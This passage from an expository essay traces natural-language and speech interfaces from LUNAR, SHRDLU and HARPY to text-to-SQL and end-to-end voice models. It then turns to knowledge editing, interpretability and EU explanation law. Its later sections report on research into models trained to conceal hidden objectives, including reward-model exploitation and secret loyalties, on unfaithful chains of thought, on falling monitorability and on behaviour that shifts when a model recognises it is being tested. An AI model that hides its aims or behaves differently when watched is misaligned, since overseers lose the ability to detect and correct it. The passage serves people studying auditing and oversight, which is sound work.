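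Woods acknowledges that LUNAR never had a full test in everyday use. Tennant complained in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors* that researchers had done little to evaluate systems like it, and that their evaluations were unsystematic and incomplete.

### A program that could give its reasons

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd completed at MIT around 1970, controlled a simulated robot arm that moved blocks and pyramids on a table. A user could tell it in English to build a stack, then ask "Why did you do that?" and get an answer.

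Suppose the user asks SHRDLU to put a red cube on a green one, and a pyramid is standing on the red cube. The goal of moving the cube leads to the goal of clearing its top, which leads to moving the pyramid. SHRDLU stored its actions along with the goals that had called for them:

| Action | Stored reason |
|---|---|
| Move the pyramid | To clear the red cube |
| Clear the red cube | To put it on the green cube |
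| Put the red cube on the green cube | The user asked |

To explain why it had moved the pyramid, SHRDLU looked up the reason in its record of goals and turned it into an English phrase. If the user asked "why?" again, it used the next row down in the record. These explanations were faithful because the recorded goals had produced the actions. Claude had no such record to consult when it inaccurately described how it had added 36 and 59.

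SHRDLU could carry out instructions in ordinary English because Winograd had written a procedure for every kind of action and a definition for every word. A table of blocks needs few procedures and definitions, and the program could have complete information about where everything was. Most subjects involve far more objects and actions, and a lot of everyday knowledge that nobody has written down.

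Even databases, which have a fixed structure, needed new work for each subject before people could query them in ordinary language. According to *Transportable Natural-Language Interfaces To Databases*, someone trained in both computational linguistics and databases had to encode the knowledge that earlier systems needed. The paper describes a prototype that could replace this specialist, but a person familiar with the database still had to supply the words and facts by answering the prototype's questions.

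Language models learn most of their vocabulary and everyday knowledge from training text, which is why they can handle so many subjects. But training does not give them a table of goals like SHRDLU's.

### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that programming in ordinary language was a mistake even as a goal. His argument in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1978), number 667 in his series of circulated notes, has four premises:

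1. A computer carries out its instructions even when they contain an obvious mistake, so programming takes care and accuracy.
2. A new interface does not simply move a fixed amount of work from the person to the machine. Communicating across it is also work, and a change can mean more work for both.
3. Formal symbols rule out many kinds of nonsense, because anyone who manipulates them has to follow a few simple rules. In ordinary language, nonsense is easy to write and hard to notice.
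4. Mathematics stagnated while it remained verbal and advanced once people had designed good symbols for it.

He concluded that machines instructed in people's native languages would be very difficult to build and just as difficult to use. He guessed that if people had never had any other way to instruct computers, they might have needed a few thousand years to develop a good enough formal system.

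The first premise is less true than it was. A language model can detect that a request makes no sense and reply with a clarifying question. However, a system that corrects mistakes without telling the user may also change a request that was unusual but intended.

The second premise is only that the work can increase, so the answer may depend on the task. A geologist with a few questions a year would probably spend longer learning LUNAR's notation than rephrasing a failed question, but someone who writes the same kinds of query every day might well find the notation quicker.

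LUNAR's design partly answers the third premise. Its users wrote English, but the machine ran a formal query, so the benefits of formal rules applied from that point on. Those rules can reject a badly formed query, but not a well-formed one that answers a different question from the one the user had in mind, so a person still has to compare the query with the intended question.

Dijkstra had raised this difficulty years earlier in a comment on MIRFAC, a system that accepted programs in mathematical notation and plain English. Its supporters hoped that people who knew the problem but not programming could check such programs. Dijkstra replied that familiar words would mislead these readers, who would probably be satisfied as soon as they recognised the problem.

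His history of mathematics is good evidence that symbols help people calculate and prove things. It is weaker evidence about how people should state a problem, since mathematicians still use a good deal of prose for that.

### Programming in English

In *Toward Natural Language Computation*, Biermann and Ballard (1980) answered critics of natural-language programming by building a system for it. They argued that careful design could overcome some of the criticisms and that others might be wrong. Their Natural Language Computer (NLC) let users type commands for calculations on tables of numbers and see the result of each command on a screen before writing the next.

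Biermann, Ballard and Sigmon published a test of NLC in 1983. Twenty-three people solved problems like those in a first programming course, and the system correctly processed 81 per cent of their sentences. If failures were independent, a ten-sentence program would have about a 12 per cent chance of being processed without a failure. The visible results are therefore important, because they let a user notice a failure, rephrase the sentence and continue.

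People also write instructions for other people in a way that does not suit a machine. Researchers at IBM had 14 undergraduates write procedures in English and found the style so unlike a programming language that they called it alien. They named two more major obstacles, which were the meanings of the words and the knowledge of the world a reader needed to follow the procedures.

### Staying within what the system understands

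In 1968 the linguist William Watt called a restricted form of English "habitable" if its users can say what they want without straying into sentences that the system does not accept. A small language can be more habitable than a much larger one if its limits are where people expect them. For example, users of a system that accepts "average concentration" but not "mean concentration" would keep running into a limit they had no reason to expect.

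Habitability is hard to achieve because people use different words for the same thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20. If a system accepts only its designer's favourite word, most users will therefore fail on their first try.

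Choosing the most popular word helps only to a degree. The probability that two people choose the same word is the sum of the squares of the words' shares. If 30 per cent of people favour one word, 20 per cent another, and 10 per cent favour each of five others, that probability is 0.09 + 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.18, and the most popular word suits 30 per cent of people. If the probability is below 0.20, the most popular word cannot suit more than about 45 per cent of people, because 0.45² is slightly more than 0.20.

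Furnas and colleagues recommended that systems accept many words for each thing. In a passage that the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes, they report that this can raise success rates by a factor of three to five.

Language models have largely removed this obstacle, since they can relate "mean", "average" and "typical" without anyone compiling a list. But while a system like LUNAR would usually fail openly when a sentence was outside its grammar, a language model can produce a fluent answer even when it processes a request incorrectly, so users may not notice the failure.

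### Questions to a database, fifty years on

The modern counterpart of LUNAR's task is text-to-SQL, which means translating an ordinary question into SQL, the standard formal language for querying databases. Scores depend heavily on how realistic the database is. Spider 2.0, a benchmark introduced by Lei, Chen and colleagues in 2024, has 632 tasks from business settings, and its databases often have more than 1,000 columns. An agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3 per cent of these tasks, compared with 91.2 per cent on the older Spider benchmark.

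A model can fail on such a database even if it has learned every word in the question. If five columns could all be called "revenue", the right one depends on how the company uses each of them, which may be written in a document or only remembered by an employee. Naur's point about unwritten knowledge of programs applies here too.

The figure of 21.3 per cent is for a 2024 model and is too old to serve as an estimate for 2026. Newer scores may be inaccurate because of flaws in the benchmarks. Jin, Choi and colleagues reported in January 2026 that experts had found errors in more than half of the questions they examined from a version of Spider 2.0 and from BIRD, another widely used benchmark. Some questions had a wrong reference answer, and others could be read in more than one way. A system could therefore lose a point for a correct query or gain one for repeating the benchmark's mistake.

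When the researchers corrected part of BIRD and retested 16 systems, the changes in score ranged from a 7 per cent fall to a 31 per cent rise. A leaderboard score is therefore a poor guide to how often a system will answer correctly on a real database. The errors also show how hard checking is, since the people who wrote these benchmarks could read SQL and were trying to get the answers right.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

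Benchmarks usually give a model everything it needs in one message, but people often work out what they want as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 language models and six tasks, including writing source code and SQL, average performance was 39 per cent lower than when the models got the complete instruction in one message.

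When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95 per cent of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause of the drop. In conversations, they tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then keep it when later messages contradicted it. Their best runs were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled.

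A real user might object to a wrong guess sooner than the simulated one did, and newer models may guess less. But users can object only to assumptions they can see, and a plausible total won't show that the model took "last month" to mean the last 30 days.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1 per cent of unstated requirements by default. But prompts that left requirements out were about twice as likely to give worse results after a change to the model or the prompt. A request that works today because the model guesses correctly may therefore stop working if the next version doesn't make the same guess.

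### One question with three answers

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks, "How much do our members spend on average?" The shop has three members. Ana has placed four orders of £20, Ben has placed one order of £100, and Cleo has ordered nothing. The total is £180, and there are at least three reasonable averages:

| Reading | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Per order | 180 / 5 | £36 |
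| Per member who has ordered | 180 / 2 | £90 |
| Per member | 180 / 3 | £60 |

The owner wanted the average per member, but one system replies only "£36", which is the answer to a different question. The owner can't tell this from the figure alone. Asking the system how it got the figure may help, but its explanation is new text and may not match the original computation.

A second system gives the same answer and displays the query that produced it:

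```
SELECT AVG(orders.amount)
FROM orders JOIN members ON orders.member_id = members.id;
```

Someone who knows SQL can see that this query averages over orders and so leaves out Cleo, who has none. The query doesn't show why the model chose this reading, and the model's internal code is still just as hard to read. But the database calculated the answer from this query alone, so the owner can check the calculation without knowing anything about the model's activations.

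This works only for owners who can read the query. Others may see the familiar words "orders", "amount" and "members" and approve the query, as Dijkstra predicted. An explanation in English would be easier to follow, but if a language model writes it, the explanation may describe the question the owner asked rather than the query that ran.

The system could instead display the question "Per order or per member?" before answering, if it detects the ambiguity. It could also have the database count the rows behind the figure, much as LUNAR printed the rocks beside its percentages. The line "£36, from 5 orders by 2 members" would let an owner who has never seen SQL notice that someone is missing.

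## Stating a problem by speech

Someone who types a question can reread it before sending it. When someone speaks a question, the machine must first identify the words. If it gets one wrong, every later step may be based on the wrong question.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) explains why people wanted to talk to computers despite this risk. Licklider, a psychologist, hoped that people and computers would soon think through problems together as they arose. He wrote that much of the interest in speech came from realising that nobody could take a military commander or a company president away from work to learn typing. He doubted that presidents needed speech, since business usually moves slowly enough for a specialist to operate the computer for them. But a commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision.

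Licklider estimated that a real working partnership would require a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, half of them basic English and half technical terms. Machines could already recognise spoken digits with 98 per cent accuracy. Experts agreed that nobody could yet build a recogniser for 2,000 words, but several organisations would gladly have tried to build one in five years, provided people spoke clearly and without an unusual accent.

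Two or three years earlier, the estimate had been ten or fifteen years, because researchers expected to need much more knowledge of how speech works. The new optimism came partly from a feeling that sophisticated programs might recognise speech well without much of that knowledge. If so, people could build a machine that recognised speech in a way they did not understand.

### Solving problems by voice

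In the early 1970s, Alphonse Chapanis and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University measured how much speech would help if a machine understood it perfectly. Chapanis and Overbey (1974), in *Studies in Interactive Communication*, put two students in separate rooms and gave each half of the information needed to solve a problem. The "seeker" had the problem, and the "source", who stood in for the machine, had most of the reference material. In one problem, the seeker had to assemble a trash can carrier from loose parts, and only the source had the instructions.

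Sixteen pairs of students each solved four problems, using a different combination of voice and typewriter each day. All the students could type at least 35 words a minute.

| Seeker | Source | Average words per pair | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks | Speaks | 1,165 | 24.8 minutes |
| Speaks | Types | 644 | About midway |
| Types | Speaks | 781 | About midway |
| Types | Types | 325 | 49.9 minutes |

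Speaking halved the time but took more than three times as many words. Chapanis, Parrish and colleagues also found that spoken exchanges were faster and wordier than written ones, and that speakers repeated the same words more often. The extra words are little trouble for a human listener, but a machine has to recognise those the user speaks and may misrecognise any of them.

Typing speed does not fully explain the difference. In an earlier experiment with high-school students, experienced typists were hardly quicker than inexperienced ones. People who spoke could search for information or handle parts while they talked, but people who wrote had to stop writing to do so.

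Ochsman and Chapanis (1974) extended the comparison to ten arrangements, including handwriting, video and several combinations. Whether a pair could speak accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in solution time, and pairs that could not speak took roughly twice as long. Handwriting was no faster than typing, and adding video made little difference.

These experiments are good evidence that speech suits practical problems with a definite answer, but they leave out the effect of recognition errors. They measured speed but not how easily someone could check the exchange afterwards. *Conferencing and Teleconferencing in Three Communication Modes* (Krueger, 1977) compared groups of two to four students who met in person, spoke from separate rooms or used teletypes. People communicated much faster when they could speak, but only the teletype gave them a printed record.

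### A five-year target

In 1971, a committee of scientists proposed a research programme on speech understanding, which ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded until 1976. Reddy recalls in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that hardly anyone had experience with systems for connected speech, in which people do not pause between words. The committee nevertheless specified that by 1976 a system should understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misinterpret fewer than 10 per cent of sentences.

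The committee made the task easier in other ways. The speakers would be in a quiet room with a good microphone, and they would use an artificial grammar to talk about one narrow subject. The system could take a few times as long to process the speech as the speech lasted, on a computer that performed 100 million instructions per second. This allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

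Reddy's group at Carnegie-Mellon University built the two most successful systems, Hearsay-II and HARPY. Both answered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, but they organised their knowledge very differently.

### Hypotheses on a blackboard

Hearsay-II divided the work among separate programs called knowledge sources. One split the sound into short segments, another proposed syllables, and others proposed words, combined them into phrases or predicted which word might come next. They communicated only through a shared store called the blackboard. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe each entry as a hypothesis with a label, such as the word "flying" or the syllable "ing", the time it occurred, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Links connected each hypothesis to those that had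 led to it.

In the main example, a user asked, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The recording lasted 2.25 seconds, and Hearsay-II took 39 main steps to interpret it. Near the end, the blackboard still contained two wrong beginnings, "are Reddy or", rated 79, and "are Reddy and", rated 78. The system had also considered "regularly" as the word after "are you", but rated it only 25. It then accepted the correct sentence and turned it into a formal request to narrow an earlier list to publications by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

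A person could read these entries and trace an error to the stage where it began. If "Feldman" were missing from the final sentence, for instance, the blackboard would show whether Hearsay-II had never proposed the word or had proposed it but chosen another. The entries were also a faithful record of the system's work, because it built its interpretation from them.

The program that proposed words from syllables typically suggested about 50 words for each syllable position. These lists contained only about 75 per cent of the words spoken, so other programs had to use the grammar to fill the gaps. A scheduler chose the most promising step each time. In one experiment, this cut the error rate from 48 to 29 per cent and the computing time by more than half, compared with running the steps in no particular order.

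### One large network

HARPY combined most of the same kinds of knowledge before anyone spoke. A program turned the grammar into a network in which every path was an allowed sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations, and adjusted the joins to account for how neighbouring words run together. The resulting network had 15,000 states, each labelled with a speech sound, and took 13 hours to compile.

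To recognise a sentence, HARPY looked for the path whose sounds best matched the recording. It worked from left to right and kept every path whose score was close enough to the best so far, a method called beam search. Suppose that lower scores mean a better match and that HARPY keeps paths within 5 points of the best. Partway through a word, the scores are:

| Path | Score so far | Added by the remaining sounds | Final score |
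|---|---|---|---|
| "Fifty" | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| "Fifteen" | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| "Sixteen" | 25 | Dropped | – |

HARPY keeps both "fifty" and "fifteen", and the later sounds show that "fifteen" fits better. A system that kept only the best path so far would have chosen "fifty". When several paths have similar scores, the search keeps more of them. HARPY typically compares each segment of sound with only about 3 per cent of the states.

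### Why HARPY did better

HARPY met the 1971 target clearly, and Hearsay-II came close.

| | Target | Hearsay-II | HARPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers tested | Many | 1 | 5 |
| Sentences tested | – | 23 | 184 |
| Misinterpreted sentences | Under 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | 60 million | 28 million |

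HARPY was probably more accurate than Hearsay-II, although the test on 23 sentences alone leaves this uncertain. Hearsay-II made two errors, or 9 per cent, and one fewer would have lowered its error rate to 4 per cent. But Reddy reports that Hearsay-II misinterpreted 16 per cent of about 100 sentences when it used the same grammar as HARPY, even though these sentences came from its training data. The same laboratory built both systems, so a rival's poor implementation of Hearsay-II is unlikely to explain the difference.

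Erman and colleagues give three main reasons for HARPY's higher accuracy. Its compiled network was so efficient that HARPY could follow more alternatives and was less likely to drop the right one early. It also had better rules for how words run together, and its developers had tested and adjusted it much more thoroughly.

Only HARPY's efficiency follows directly from compiling the knowledge. Erman and colleagues call the difference in rules an accident of history and see no major reason why Hearsay-II could not have used HARPY's. HARPY was tested more partly because, once compiled, it took less computation to run, and partly because its developers had settled its design earlier.

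Two older systems from the laboratory help separate these causes. Hearsay-I used cooperating programs, while Dragon put its knowledge into one network and searched every path. Over a wide range of tasks, Dragon got 51 per cent of sentences wrong and Hearsay-I 69 per cent, but Dragon was about five to ten times slower. According to the abstract of Lowerre's 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, HARPY came out of a systematic analysis of the design choices in these two systems. The single network was more accurate in both comparisons, but it also considered more alternatives, so the wider search may have mattered more than how the system stored its knowledge.

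HARPY's code was still partly readable, so the comparison doesn't show that unreadable codes perform better. People had written its grammar and pronunciations, its states had labels, and any path through the network spelled out a sentence. But compiling made it harder to see which rule had produced a given connection. Compacting the network could also remove some of the grammar's restrictions, so someone who read only the grammar could be wrong about which sentences HARPY would accept.

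HARPY's advantage also depended on a small, rigid language. Reddy notes that its network took a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words. Erman and colleagues expected that more complex kinds of knowledge would be hard to fit into the network. With later learned networks, people no longer had to write that knowledge down, but these networks also have no written grammar for readers to consult.

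### Two ways to build a voice assistant

Current voice assistants use one of two basic designs. In a cascade, one model turns speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and a third model reads the answer aloud. An end-to-end speech model takes in sound and produces sound without needing text in between.

For an end-to-end model, the sound is usually first converted into a sequence of learned audio codes. Suppose a short slice of sound is described by the numbers (0.9, 0.3), and training has produced a list with the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first entry is nearer, so its position in the list becomes the code. A second list can then encode the remainder, (−0.1, 0.3). A long enough series of codes can preserve the speaker's words, voice, tone and timing, but there is no dictionary for looking up which of these a given code represents.

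A cascade can lose information that changes the meaning of a request. "Delete the old drafts" is a command if the speaker's voice falls at the end, but may be a question if it rises. If the transcript leaves out the question mark, the language model can't recover it from the sound. An end-to-end model receives the tone, but the user can't see whether the model used it.

A cascade can also be slower. If its stages take 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 seconds after the speaker stops, and each waits for the one before, the user hears nothing for 1.1 seconds. Designers can shorten the silence by overlapping the stages. An end-to-end model does not have to wait for a finished transcript, but it still takes time to produce an answer.

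The transcript is the cascade's main advantage for someone who wants to check it. The language model receives only this text from the recording, so the transcript shows exactly what reached the model. Designers can add text to an end-to-end model too. Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, produces text alongside its audio, but that text contains Moshi's words, not the user's.

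### Fifteen or fifty

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks aloud, "How many orders came in over the last fifteen days?" The shop received 12 orders in that time and 41 in the last fifty days. The system mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", queries the shop's database and answers, "Forty-one."

| Stage | Cascade | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the request | The transcript says "fifty" | The audio codes and activations have no readable labels |
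| Querying the database | The query asks for the last 50 days | The query asks for the last 50 days |
| Preparing the answer | Text says "Forty-one" | A text stream, if there is one, says "Forty-one" |
| Speaking | The owner hears "Forty-one" | The owner hears "Forty-one" |

With the cascade, the owner could catch the mistake by glancing at the transcript, without knowing any formal language. The end-to-end model produces nothing readable before the query. A text stream like Moshi's would not help, because it contains only the answer. If the model had answered from a document in its prompt instead of querying a database, there would be no query to check.

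A designer who added a separate speech recogniser to the end-to-end system and displayed its transcript would not reliably show the owner how the main model had interpreted the speech. The recogniser might correctly write "fifteen" while the main model acted on "fifty", and the correct transcript would then give the owner more reason to trust the wrong answer.

Both designs could let the owner hear the error by including the period in the reply, as in "Forty-one orders in the last fifty days." This helps only if the period comes from the query that ran. The reply also takes longer to say, and the owner has to listen for the number of days as well as the number of orders.

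### Separating hearing from understanding

Researchers can measure how much worse a system does with spoken requests by giving it the same requests in typed form. Erman and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested Hearsay-II, counting an interpretation as correct if it led to the same query as a perfect transcript would have. Hearsay-II got at least one word wrong in 19 per cent of the sentences, but only 9 per cent led to a different query. About half of the sentences with recognition errors therefore still led to the same query.

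This comparison isolates speech recognition errors, because even a perfect transcript can lead to the wrong query. With a cascade, researchers can check each failure for a transcription error. An end-to-end model may also do worse on spoken requests than on typed ones, but its answers alone do not show whether it misrecognized the words or recognized them correctly and reasoned less well.

To find out, researchers have to look inside the model. Hearsay-II's designers gave sounds, words and phrases separate levels on the blackboard, whereas nobody assigns such levels to the layers of an end-to-end model. Researchers could train probes, the small classifiers that predict a property from activations, on each layer. The recordings would have to distinguish three things that usually occur together:

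- Sound: "four" and "for" sound alike, so a probe that responds only to sound should treat them the same.
- Word identity: a probe for the word "fifteen" should work for speakers and accents that were not in its training data, and should tell "four" from "for" in a sentence.
- Meaning: a probe for the number 15 should also respond to the French word "quinze", if the model has learned French.

Without such controls, a probe could distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty" by the length of the recording alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits activations into a few active units called latents, could suggest properties that nobody had thought to label. Its latents would need the same tests, since one that responds to "fifteen" might represent the word, the number or just a long "ee" sound.

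Suppose that, for the owner's request, a probe in an early layer correctly finds "fifteen", but one in a later layer finds "fifty". The model probably received enough information from the recording and lost or changed it afterwards. Activation patching could then test whether the query depends on the later layer. If it does, replacing that layer's activations with those from a clearer recording of "fifteen" should change the query from 50 days to 15.

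## What follows when the code cannot be read

Even after someone finds the layer where a network turns "fifteen" into "fifty", repairing the error is harder than rewriting a faulty line of source code. The weights behind the error also serve many other purposes, and nobody has a list of them. Without such a list, it is also hard to check a model for hidden aims or to explain its decisions to the people they affect.

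### Repairing a stored fact

Most research on repair deals with single facts. ROME, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022, treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a memory. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) explains that the matrix W turns a key k into a value v, so Wk = v. The key represents a subject, such as Lionel Messi, and the value represents something the model has learned about him. To change his team from Barcelona to Inter Miami, ROME first searches for a value v* that leads to the new answer. It then adds a correction Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k is approximately v*.

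A correction for one subject can affect others. Suppose Messi's key is (1, 0) and another player's key is (0.6, 0.8). The simplest correction changes each value in proportion to how far its key points in Messi's direction, so the other player's value moves 60 per cent as much as Messi's. ROME uses statistics about many other subjects to reduce this effect, but the effect is hard to avoid when a layer stores subjects on overlapping directions.

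Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, restored the original activations in a few layers, and measured how much of the answer's lost probability this recovered. In one example, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" as the answer for the Space Needle's city from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring a few layers would recover half the loss if it raised the probability to 0.462.

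In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J had learned. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the success of the editing method ROME, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Edits scored above 96 per cent on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among most layers to explain. But the researchers found much the same with other measures of success and other editing methods, and when they tried to erase facts instead of replacing them.

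Information may build up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. If so, tracing can correctly show where a network carries a fact and still be a poor guide to where to change it.

In later work, Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced region but did not match it exactly, so they chose layers by trying edits directly. The traced location can also depend on how a sentence is phrased. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20 for different phrasings.

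### What an edit leaves behind

If Messi changes teams, he also changes leagues and probably the country he lives in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a language model also updates related facts like these. Average accuracy was only 38 to 66 per cent, even though they counted just the edits that had worked and the questions the model could answer beforehand. In at least 68 per cent of the failures they examined, the model gave a different wrong answer or none at all, rather than repeating the old one.

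Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than ROME, by 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. It also leaves the correction where a person can read it, but someone has to supply the fact every time.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, offer an explanation for the poor results of edits. They found that switching off 5 to 15 per cent of the weights in an edited layer made the original answer more probable than the new one again for 68 to 82 per cent of edits, even though they had chosen those weights using other edits. The old fact must therefore have survived in the model. Their analysis suggests that the edit produces such a strong signal that later layers attend to it too much, which suppresses the old fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a similar problem with further training, after which a model could give the new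 answer to a question but accept both the old and the new one as correct when asked to check them. The survival of old facts matters most when an edit is meant to remove something dangerous or private.

Earlier reports of near-perfect editing depended partly on lenient tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, point out that many tests fed the model the correct words as it answered and cut off its output at the length of the right answer. When the model had to answer unaided, average success fell from about 96 per cent to 38.5 per cent. After 1,000 successive edits, it was about 10 per cent.

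Edits can also cause damage that the usual tests miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. With the most cautious editing method, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. But on facts that nobody had edited, the model became less discriminating about when to trust a document over its own answer, and the variation in its preference between the two fell by 36 per cent. The paper is a single-author preprint and its cleanest result concerns one model, but it shows why passing the usual tests cannot establish that an edit was harmless.

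### Searching for a hidden aim

Auditing a model is harder than editing it because the auditor does not know what the fault is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and its training data, and their methods included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, emphasises that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. Because the fourth team lacked the data as well as the internals, the result cannot show how much the SAEs contributed.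 An outside auditor may well lack access to both too.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and did not look inside the target. SAEs helped little, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent.

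Some internal tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Even then, the agent often used a tool too little, could not separate relevant results from noise, or did not form the right hypothesis from a good clue. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger investigator might get more from the same tools.

Tests on models with deliberately planted biases may also overstate how well auditing by conversation works. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model stated its planted bias and how often an audit without internal tools succeeded. A model that acquired a bias by accident might state it less readily.

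Anthropic already uses internal evidence before releasing models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports its safety tests, describes suppressing the model's representations related to being tested. Misbehaviour then increased in some tests, so the model's good behaviour had partly depended on those representations. Verbalizers also helped Anthropic explain the unexpected Russian replies in its 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Such evidence adds to behavioural tests and can help researchers decide what to investigate next, but it cannot rule out a hidden aim.

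### Reading the written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than activations, but it may not be faithful, because the model can compute things that never appear in it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

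The hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that required long calculations, and found that the models' written reasoning nearly always showed when they had used a hint. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about work that a model can do only by writing it out.

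Researchers at OpenAI use the term monitorability for how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task, from its reasoning. Even incomplete reasoning can be useful for this. In their 2025 tests, monitors that read the reasoning generally did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. But in September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Developers who rely on written reasoning as a safeguard cannot assume that results from one model apply to the next.

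### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires some explanations, but not of internal codes. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to ensure that the organisations using these systems can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also give these organisations instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks, and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output.

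Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for an explanation. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

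Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a system scored the applicant below the bank's minimum. The bank could explain that the score was the reason, and that missed payments lowered it most. To check the second claim, it could change the payment history in the application and run the system again, without examining any activations. This would show that the payments mattered, but not how the network used them.

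Neither article mentions weights or activations. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach under data protection law in its 2025 judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A full printout of a network's weights would presumably not be enough either.

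A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems classed as high-risk, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on it before the postponed rules apply.

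### Reading all of it, or only what is useful

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the right response is to learn to read the code. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that a deceptive model could behave well whenever people test it, so behaviour alone cannot rule out deception. He wants methods that can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives researchers' complete access to a network as one reason for optimism, but says nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will be able to explain.

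The main difficulty is that an auditor who declares a model safe is claiming that something is absent. SAEs cannot yet support such a claim, because different runs find different latents. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, an auditor would still have to find out what they do together.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda more modestly recommends treating internal evidence as one layer of defence among several. His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes judging methods by whether they help with specific tasks, and trying simple ones first. The probes for Gemini are good evidence for this approach, because they were useful and took little compute even though nobody had decoded the rest of the network.

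But researchers can score a task only if it has a known answer. Methods that do well on known problems may fail on a kind of deception that nobody has seen, which worries Amodei most. It is also hard to tell from a partial reading what it has left out.

### Safeguards that do not need a full reading

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to trying to explain networks part by part. They argue that years of work have produced few practical results, possibly because models are too complex to explain briefly. If a few pages could explain everything a model does, the model would not need so many weights. People study the weather through large-scale patterns rather than individual molecules, and they recommend a similar approach to AI.

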